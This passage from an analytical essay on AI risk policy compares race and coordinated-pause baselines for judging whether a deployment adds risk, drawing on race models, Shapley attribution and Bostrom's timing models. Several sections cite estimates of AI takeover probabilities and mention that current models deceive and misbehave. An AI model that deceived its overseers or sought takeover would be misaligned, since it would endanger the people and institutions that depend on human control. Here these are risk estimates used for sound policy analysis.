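Tarashev and colleagues' method also needs a risk figure for every possible subset of the banks. Applied to AI developers, it would need figures for four combinations if there were two developers and 1,024 if there were ten, and only one combination can ever be observed. Sampling the orders at random, as Ferguson and colleagues do, reduces the arithmetic, but each sampled order still needs its own risk estimates. In their examples, Tarashev and colleagues assume that a bank's losses have the same statistical properties whichever other banks are in the system, though they acknowledge that real banks pass shocks to one another. For AI companies in a race, this assumption would leave out how the companies affect one another's risk, which is what the calculation is meant to measure.

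The calculation also requires an assumption about what developers outside a given subset are doing. The version above assumes that they are paused. In Shapley's original definition, a group's worth is what it can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead assumes that outsiders do whatever minimises the harm.

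Mu and Najib's example closely resembles the pause comparison. Two driverless cars approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and a crash is certain. If both had braked, one would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the other a 60% chance, so the risk of both failing and crashing would have been 12%. Mu and Najib treat the remaining 88 percentage points as avoidable and divide them by the Shapley method. The car with the better brakes gets 64 points and the other gets 24, because the first could have done more to prevent the crash. The 12% corresponds to the pause baseline because it is the lowest risk the cars could have reached by acting together.

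Whether one assumes that outsiders brake or that they minimise the harm makes no difference with cars, but it does with the two developers. If the reckless developer deploys, the careful one minimises the risk by deploying as well, so the figure for "reckless developer only" becomes 20% instead of 21%. The shares are then 1 point for the careful developer and 14 for the reckless one. The careful developer no longer gets credit for lowering the risk, because it is already assumed to do so. Nobody's share can be negative under this rule, because moving a developer into the group fixes its behaviour, which can only reduce the options for minimising harm.

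The Shapley division still requires an estimate of the risk under a pause. If that risk were 6% instead of 5%, and the other three figures stayed the same, the careful developer's share would be zero. At 7% it would be −0.5 percentage points. Real estimates will be much less precise than these figures, so whether a small share is positive or negative probably shouldn't count for much.

A share of the total is also a poor guide to what one developer should do next. The careful developer's share is positive, but if it stayed out to reduce that share to zero, the risk would rise from 20% to 21%. Sempere argues that people do better by maximising their Shapley values than by maximising their individual effects. In one example, twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 units, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If they all maximise their individual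 effects, they choose the joint project and produce 100 units, compared with 200 if they all maximise their Shapley values. This is a good argument for a rule that everyone follows, but the reckless developer isn't following it.

Finally, a company's share of the added risk differs from the chance that its model causes the catastrophe. Tarashev and colleagues similarly distinguish a bank's contribution to systemic risk from its participation in a crisis, meaning the losses expected at that bank if a crisis occurs. They recommend using contribution for rules meant to limit a bank's effect on the system, and participation for pricing insurance. The four percentages in the example don't measure participation. The careful developer's model might directly cause some of the catastrophes even if its presence makes the world slightly safer overall.

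### Applying a limit

Suppose a safety specification allows a deployment to add at most 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand. The results are:

| Measure | Careful developer | Reckless developer | Sum | Which deployments pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk if the rival deploys anyway | −1 | +13 | 12 | Careful only |
| Added risk if the rival pauses | +2 | +16 | 18 | Neither |
| Added risk against a coordinated pause | +15 | +15 | 30 | Neither |
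| Shapley share | +0.5 | +14.5 | 15 | Neither |

The careful developer passes only when its risk is measured against the race. Its Shapley share is five times the limit, and its score against a pause exceeds the limit by far more. To pass against a pause, it would have to reduce the risk from 21% to 5.1%, which would mean cancelling nearly all the danger from a rival it doesn't control.

If a limit of 0.1 points is too strict, x could be raised. Under the Shapley division, any limit from 0.5 to just under 14.5 points would let the careful developer through and stop the reckless one. Under the pause comparison, no choice of x can separate them, because a limit below 15 points blocks both developers and a limit of 15 or more passes both.

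Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem finding a concept of risk that stays comparable while remaining sensitive to risk that builds up across the whole ecosystem. Neither the race comparison nor the pause comparison does both. The race comparison distinguishes the reckless developer (13 points) from the careful one (−1), but these figures would be much the same if other developers had already pushed the background risk up to 50%. The pause comparison's 15 points would include all the accumulated risk that a pause would have prevented, but wouldn't show where it came from.

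### When deployment would beat a pause

On risk alone, and leaving aside the benefits of a new model, the pause comparison favours deployment only when the world with the deployment is safer than the one in which everybody holds back. In other words, pausing must have raised the risk:

own contribution + coordination gap < 0

In the example, the risk under the pause would have to be above 20%, four times the assumed figure. A pause with no effect would bring both scores to zero, so the pause would have to increase the risk, for instance by ending in a faster race. If that brought the risk under the pause to 23%, the careful and reckless developers would both score −3 and easily pass the limit, even though the risk would be 13 points lower if the reckless developer alone stayed out.

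## Estimating how much risk a pause would remove

The 16-point coordination gap in the two-developer example comes from invented percentages. Estimates of the real gap rely on models and judgement. Models of races give good reasons to expect a gap, but its size depends mostly on what safety researchers would achieve with extra time, which nobody has measured.

### Why competitors take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1,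 a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

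s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). (If μ is at least en, capability matters so much that skimping on safety isn't worth it, and the risk is zero.)

With μ and the enmity e both set to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving e lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

If all n teams agreed to take every precaution, each would still have a 1-in-n chance of winning, and there would be no disasters. This agreement is the closest thing in the model to a coordinated pause. If one of three teams dropped out without such an agreement, the risk of disaster would fall by 17 points, but the other two would still race at 50% risk, so the coordination gap is 50 points. With two teams the gap is zero, because the remaining team would have no rival and so no reason to cut corners.

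Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the risk rises from 50% to 67%. This could be a problem for a pause that relies on inspections, because developers who learn how close their rivals are might race harder if the pause collapses.

The model assumes that the teams already know how to build AI safely and only have to choose to take the precautions. It does not include the passage of time or any learning. All the risk in the model therefore comes from competition, and a pause that only postponed the race would not reduce it. This makes the model better evidence for an agreement on precautions than for a pause.

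*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

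When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a firm staying out of the race would still suffer the catastrophe if one occurred, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The fact that companies keep building is therefore poor evidence that they think the race is safe.

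Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A pause baseline that only took away resources could leave a small industry with less safety work.

### A race with percentages attached

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the effect of a common limit on speed. In Gan's model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI fully automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It uses the hazard formula described earlier, in which the danger falls as safety knowledge grows.

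Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. The labs under a common rule want the extra month if

V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, set at 0.25%. A racing lab wants it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, κ is how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. With three labs, the multiplied rate is 0.75%, and competition to win the market adds 7.5%. A racing lab would therefore delay for a month only if the delay added about 33 times as much safety as the labs would require if they decided together.

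In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the risk would be 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%. If only one lab slowed to the pace the common rule requires, its rivals would slow down somewhat too, and the risk would be 57%.

That last figure is close to a race baseline, because the restrained lab spends only 0.06% of its computing power on capability research. The coordination gap is then about 51 points for a pause of any length and about 10 points for one limited to a year. The lab's own contribution is 18 points in both cases.

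These figures also depend on how rivals respond when one lab holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slower should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the value every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's participation induces others to race. If so, the world without Anthropic is safer than it would otherwise appear. Anthropic's own contribution then accounts for more of the added risk and the coordination gap for less, but the total added risk compared with a pause stays the same.

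### What extra time buys

Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing AI down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compared studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

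The argument is plausible, but "greatly" is vague. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Gan's models get around this by working backwards. The AI Futures Project had given an example in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and regulation based on outside risk assessments lowers this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and asks how productive safety research would have to be. The calculation goes like this:

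1. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75.
2. A year of safety research multiplies the hazard of everything that follows by 0.36, which leaves 0.49.
3. The models already in use add about 0.02 during the pause, for a total of 0.51.
4. A cumulative hazard of 0.51 corresponds to a risk of 40%.

Gan fitted the 0.36 in the second step to make the answer 40%. The calculation is not evidence that a year's pause removes 35 points of risk, because Gan assumed that it does. It is still useful for testing how the result changes under other assumptions. In the racing paper, Gan varies the productivity of safety research from three quarters of the fitted value to twice that value. A year's pause then removes between 26 and 38 points, although the risk at full speed ranges from 86% down to 32%.

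If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would increase the risk, because each generation of models would be in use for longer with no better protection. This is the simplest way for the coordination gap to turn negative, and it could happen even if the treaty were well written and nobody cheated.

Some researchers disagree with Amodei and think a year or two would be too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would probably require an international agreement, because the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. In his view, a one-year pause could still remove a lot of risk, but the world would be far from safe when it ended.

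How much risk a pause removes also depends on when it starts. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, so a pause has to begin before then to prevent most of it. Jurkovic (2026) judges in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment during a rapid takeoff, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within a similar period and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If they are right, a baseline in which the pause starts in 2029 might remove very little risk.

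### How much delay a pause buys

Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which projects when AI will reach milestones with and without a given policy. The inputs are so uncertain that the results range widely around this median. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

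The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better methods, which will make the next training run more effective. Requiring a company to wait before using each new model for AI research has a larger effect, because the wait recurs with every model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

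Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a similar test with the same group's takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

The 2 to 3 days come from Anthropic delaying one activity at one company, so they do not show that a coordinated pause would achieve little. If every company delayed the same activity but continued its research, the effect might still be only a few days. If they all stopped capability research as well, a six-week halt would delay progress by closer to six weeks. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, describes American and Chinese action that moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is a recommendation rather than a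 forecast, so the ten years are not a measurement of what pauses achieve either.

The estimate also measures time and not risk. Converting days into percentage points again requires a figure for the productivity of safety research.

### Stored-up computing power

The chips and better training methods that pile up during a pause are usually called an "overhang". Critics worry that developers will use them all at once when the pause ends, so that AI improves fastest just when it is most dangerous.

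Some of the overhang would build up even under strict rules. The AI Futures Project notes that if companies had to spend all their computing power on customers, they could generate training data in advance and would keep finding more efficient ways to run their models. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers restricting the use of new models inside companies over delaying training, partly because a delay in training would create an overhang of better methods.

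Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of how much an overhang would reduce the benefit of a pause. The 40% figure assumes that the stock of chips stops growing during the one-year pause. If computing power instead keeps doubling every six months, and the labs then go back to spending half of it on capability research, the takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18. The year's pause would then delay the end of the takeoff by only about five months. The risk would be about 52%, which means the overhang would cancel roughly a third of the benefit.

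The same chips could also make the restart safer. After a year, the labs have four times as much computing power, so they can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of it instead of half, and spend the rest on safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that a policy along these lines would reduce the risk from 75% to 8%. The lab would put all its computing power into safety first, then develop at the original speed and keep all the spare capacity on safety. (It would also serve no customers for two years.)

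The labs in these two cases use their chips differently. In the 52% case, safety research gets only its usual 5% of computing power during the pause, and the labs then go back to using half for capability research. In the 8% case, safety research gets all the computing power during the pause and, afterward, whatever isn't needed to continue development at the original speed. If an agreement lapses completely on its last day, the labs decide how to restart, and competition would push them to go as fast as they could.

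### Work that moves to less careful developers

The other common objection is that a pause would shift frontier work to less careful developers. A pause that binds all the leading developers removes much of this problem, but outsiders can catch up, and participants can cheat.

The chance that a rival will catch up is a reason to limit the delay to about a year. In Gan's racing model, that limit raises the risk under a common rule from 6% to 47%. The risk may be higher still, because the model leaves out what a reckless rival might do after taking the lead.

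The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models on the outputs of American models and might steal American methods. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can go slower without falling behind because its main advantage is in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety and security and still keep up.

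Parrack also thinks that going slower might not delay progress much overall, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause work and cancel a release. A lead is also of little use if rivals can steal it overnight. A slower pace would give companies time to protect their models from spies, but they would have to use the time that way.

These arguments suggest that a year's pause would sacrifice less than people often assume, but they don't show that American companies could safely stop for five years while China continued. Parrack considers the possibility that export controls fail or that China pools its computing power, and either would make the nine-to-one ratio less reassuring. Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly can make things worse.

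### Safety research that needs frontier models

Researchers may need to study more advanced models before they can make those models safe. If so, pausing now would delay the safety work along with the danger. Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023 for this reason, and it could apply again.

A halt on training leaves today's models available, and Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from them. So a pause could still be useful, though the objection does mean that its second year might achieve less than its first. Waiting for more advanced models to study may make research more productive, but, as Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, it leaves the models that come before that research unprotected.

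Labs can also do more safety research without a pause. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers labs that move computing power from customers to safety researchers, with most of the extra work done early. Capabilities arrive on the original dates, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic scenario. Rules that also cut capability research lower the risk by at most one more percentage point, given the same limits on delay and on the services customers lose.

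If researchers get far more computing power in the pause world than in the race world, part of the coordination gap comes from that extra effort, not from stopping. To isolate the effect of the halt, an analyst would have to compare worlds with equal safety budgets, but companies in a race might not keep to such a budget without some further agreement. In the racing paper, when Gan requires every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs race faster and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4%.

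### Estimates with and without a slowdown

Most published estimates of AI risk give one overall number, but not the risk if developers slowed down. The table lists some estimates that give both.

| Estimate | Risk at full speed | Risk with the change | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | about 40% | Outside assessors limit the risk at American companies |
| Gan, unlimited delay | 75% | 6% | A common rule stretches the takeoff to 69 months |
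| Gan, limited delay | 75% | 47% | A common rule adds at most 12 months |
| Gan, lower risk | 25% | 4% | A common rule with unlimited delay |
| Gan, safety first | 75% | 8% | Labs do safety research first, then develop at the original speed |
| Gan, no delay | 75% | 51% | Safety researchers get computing power from customers |

The six estimates are not independent. Gan took the 75% and the 40% from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Gan also describes the results as an illustrative scenario. The table helps show how much the design of a slowdown matters, but all its figures rest on a few people's judgement.

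Other estimates of the starting risk vary widely. Gan notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also gave 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The 25% comes from Samotsvety Forecasting, which in 2022 gave that chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Some of the disagreement is about whether a rapid takeoff will happen at all, and estimates that assume one should be higher. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) accepts that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or create severe risks.

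The coordination gap can't be larger than the risk in the race baseline. Someone who puts that risk at 5% must think a pause would remove at most 5 percentage points, however well people used the time. But the limit in the earlier safety specification was only 0.1 points. If a pause removed a tenth of a 5% risk, the gap would be 0.5 points, so even a deployment that had no effect on the risk would be at five times the limit.

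## Counting what a pause would cost

A limit on added risk leaves out the benefits of taking that risk. The two developers' models might cure diseases or make people richer, and a pause would postpone those benefits along with the danger. We have to measure the risk and the benefits on the same scale before calling a deployment net-harmful.

### The break-even rule

Let V be the value at stake, meaning everything good that the catastrophe would destroy, including the future benefits of AI itself. A pause is worth having if

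risk removed × V > cost of delay

If a pause removes 15 percentage points of risk, as in the two-developer example, and delays the benefits of AI by two years, with each year of delay reducing V by 1%, then the pause gains 15% of V and loses 2%. It is well worth having.

Plausible numbers can reverse this result. If the two-year pause removes only 1 point of risk, it gains 1% of V but still loses 2%. If a pause removes 15 points but delays the benefits by 20 years, it gains 15% and loses about 20%. And if the average catastrophe destroys only a tenth of V, removing 15 points of risk gains 1.5%, which is less than the 2% lost to a two-year delay.

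The 15 points are based on both developers pausing, so the cost has to include the delayed benefits of both developers' models. It should also reflect the length of the delay, which may differ from the length of the pause. During a halt on training, for example, people would go on using existing models and would lose only what new ones would have added.

The hardest number to defend is the 1% a year.

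### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of delay in years of life lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that behaved as intended might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. A launch kills everyone with probability x. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left to live on average; after a successful launch, they have 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

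(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 40 years is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate forever would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Bostrom considers this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

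The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that a successful launch would reverse ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if each of those 60 years were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

A pause is supposed to end, so "never" is the wrong alternative for judging one. Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. People die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch (1/40) and m₁ of about 0.07% after it. The risk of a launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Waiting costs the lives of those who die in the meantime, but gives everyone else a safer launch. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

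p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*)

If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about eight months to fall to p*, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 5%, it is already below p*, so under the model, launching at once is better than waiting.

Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because researchers soon finish most of the work. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best wait is zero, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

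Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% discount rate) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As above, and life is twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
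| As above, and extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the extra years are centuries away, while a failed launch would kill people now. If life after the launch is much better, though, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Diminishing utility also favours waiting. Ten more years mean less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30, so the prospect of a very long life justifies less risk.

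Assuming a better life after the launch raises the acceptable risk only up to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and the risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching at a risk above 34%, because waiting would improve the chance of getting it.

Bostrom also lets the speed of safety research vary, and expects it to be fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is available today with a 50% risk, which falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years. If a medical breakthrough cut the ordinary death rate to its post-launch level during the pause, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. With a starting risk of 20%, doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the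 best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

These results lead Bostrom to the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, before anyone has a dangerous model to study. Bostrom's model favors his timing because it places the AI risk at launch. In the model, a finished AGI waiting in a laboratory adds no danger unless the analyst raises the background death rate to represent it.

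The constant death rate of 2.5% also overstates deaths during a short pause. It implies that about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come later, when today's young people are old. Using 0.8% in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years, though the true answer would be somewhat lower because the population ages during the wait. The 1% a year in the break-even example is therefore reasonable for a short delay, if only people alive today count and successful AI would prevent nearly all deaths.

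### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

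Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He doesn't endorse the paper's moral perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also argues that people's concern for their children favours waiting and concern for their elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel.

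This defence of the calculation is fair, but it makes the calculation a weak guide to policy. The paper states that it does not recommend any particular policy.

Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom calculates what would happen if medicine greatly reduced the death rate without superintelligence, but never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait and said that progress had been slow so far, but he gave no probability. The probability matters because a breakthrough could lengthen the pause from about one year to six or fifteen.

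One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The first model therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years each. A commenter argued that almost everyone would find the second option horrifying, and that the first is worse still because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy, and that a lottery in which someone kills people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. That difference may explain why the second option is so repellent, but it doesn't answer the point about descendants.

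### Counting future generations

Counting future generations in the break-even rule makes V vastly larger but barely changes how much value a short delay loses. If humanity could last another million years and every year counts equally, a two-year delay loses about 0.0002% of V, so the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.0002 percentage points. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, in theory, even very long delays can be worthwhile from this perspective if they lower existential risk.

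This reasoning applies to extinction and other permanent losses. A catastrophe that killed ten million people would be terrible, but if humanity recovered within a century, it would destroy only a tiny part of a million-year future.

The answer can change even if we value future people less than the living. In another comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for another 1,008 years, down from 1,120. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

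The commenters disagreed about how much people do care about the future. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest terms. Another thought that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive went on to live happily. Bostrom is surely right that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. But the reader's calculation requires only a modest concern for the future.

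### Wealth against extinction

AI could also make people richer, but economists have good reasons to think that people who are already rich value extra wealth less than extra life. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines when to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

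Economists usually use a parameter, γ, to represent how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how much depends on γ. Suppose AI raises living standards by 8% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and suppose it starts at 5. Another year of AI is worth the risk if

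8% > 1% × v

so the planner should stop when v reaches 8. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The results are:

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3% |

Two planners who agree on the growth rate and the danger could therefore differ sixfold in how much risk they would accept. Bostrom's results change much less with diminishing utility, partly because he applies it to length of life and uses a γ of only 0.26.

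Jones also considers an AI that reduces ordinary mortality, and finds that the tolerable risk is then much greater. The benefit and the danger are both measured in lives, so growing richer no longer gives people the same reason to be cautious. Someone who expects AI to bring faster growth and better gadgets should be much keener on a pause than someone who expects it to cure ageing, even if they agree about the risk.

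Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends Jones's model to pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had missed the best solutions in some cases, and in the new version a pause is worthwhile for some parameter values.

### Dangers other than AI

Wars and pandemics wouldn't stop during a pause. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could help prevent them, and that a large nuclear war or engineered pandemic would be devastating for people alive today even if humanity eventually recovered. He thinks a much slower and more cautious pace would be better, even considering only people alive today, if they could somehow be made safe from such dangers and from ordinary causes of death.

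*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this continuing background risk against the one-off risk of launching AI. The best time to launch is when safety research is raising the chance of a successful launch at the same proportional rate as background risk is lowering the chance of surviving until then. If the launch risk starts at the same 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait depends on the size of the other dangers that successful AI would remove. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait is 29 years, which lowers the launch risk to 0.9%. If they have a 1% chance each year, the best wait is about eight years, which lowers the launch risk to 8.7%. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

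A background danger counts against a pause only if new models would have reduced it. If nuclear war is equally likely with and without them, it doesn't affect the comparison. New models could also make war or pandemics more likely, in which case a pause would reduce those dangers.

Existing AI models also remain dangerous during a pause, which Gan calls the "exposure cost" of waiting. An analyst who has already included this danger in the risk of the pause world shouldn't count it again as a drawback of delay. The same applies to leakage to less careful developers and to the overhang.

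### Authoritarian power and pauses that never end

Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first is a strong objection to a pause by democracies alone. It applies to a coordinated pause only insofar as those states might cheat, or might use the time to catch up and take the lead when the pause ends.

The break-even rule can include this. Suppose that an authoritarian state's dominance would destroy half of V, and that a pause raises the probability of that dominance by 10 percentage points. That adds 5% of V to the expected loss from the pause. In the original example, the pause gained 15% of V and lost 2%, so the net gain would still be 8%. The pause would stop being worthwhile if it raised the probability of authoritarian dominance by more than 26 points.

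The relevant cost is how a pause would change authoritarian risk compared with continuing the race, and it could raise or lower that risk. Scher and colleagues think the race carries the greater risk. Bostrom worries more about enforcement, because the global controls needed to prevent cheating might lead towards a totalitarian world government.

Bostrom also fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban, with each new group of decision-makers finding its own reasons for delay. Even a small chance of this can mean a larger expected loss than the planned delay. If the benefits of advanced AI make up half of V, a 5% chance of losing them forever is an expected loss of 2.5% of V, compared with 2% for the planned two-year pause.

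## Which comparison decides whether a deployment is harmful

Once risks and benefits are on the same scale, we still have to choose which two worlds to compare. In the two-developer example, the careful developer's deployment lowers the risk of catastrophe from 21% to 20% if its rival deploys anyway, but 20% is 15 points above the risk under a coordinated pause. Philosophers have long disagreed about which comparison makes an act harmful, and most of their answers don't lead to the 15. (The calculations below leave benefits out, since they change the totals but not the choice of baseline.)

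### What would have happened otherwise

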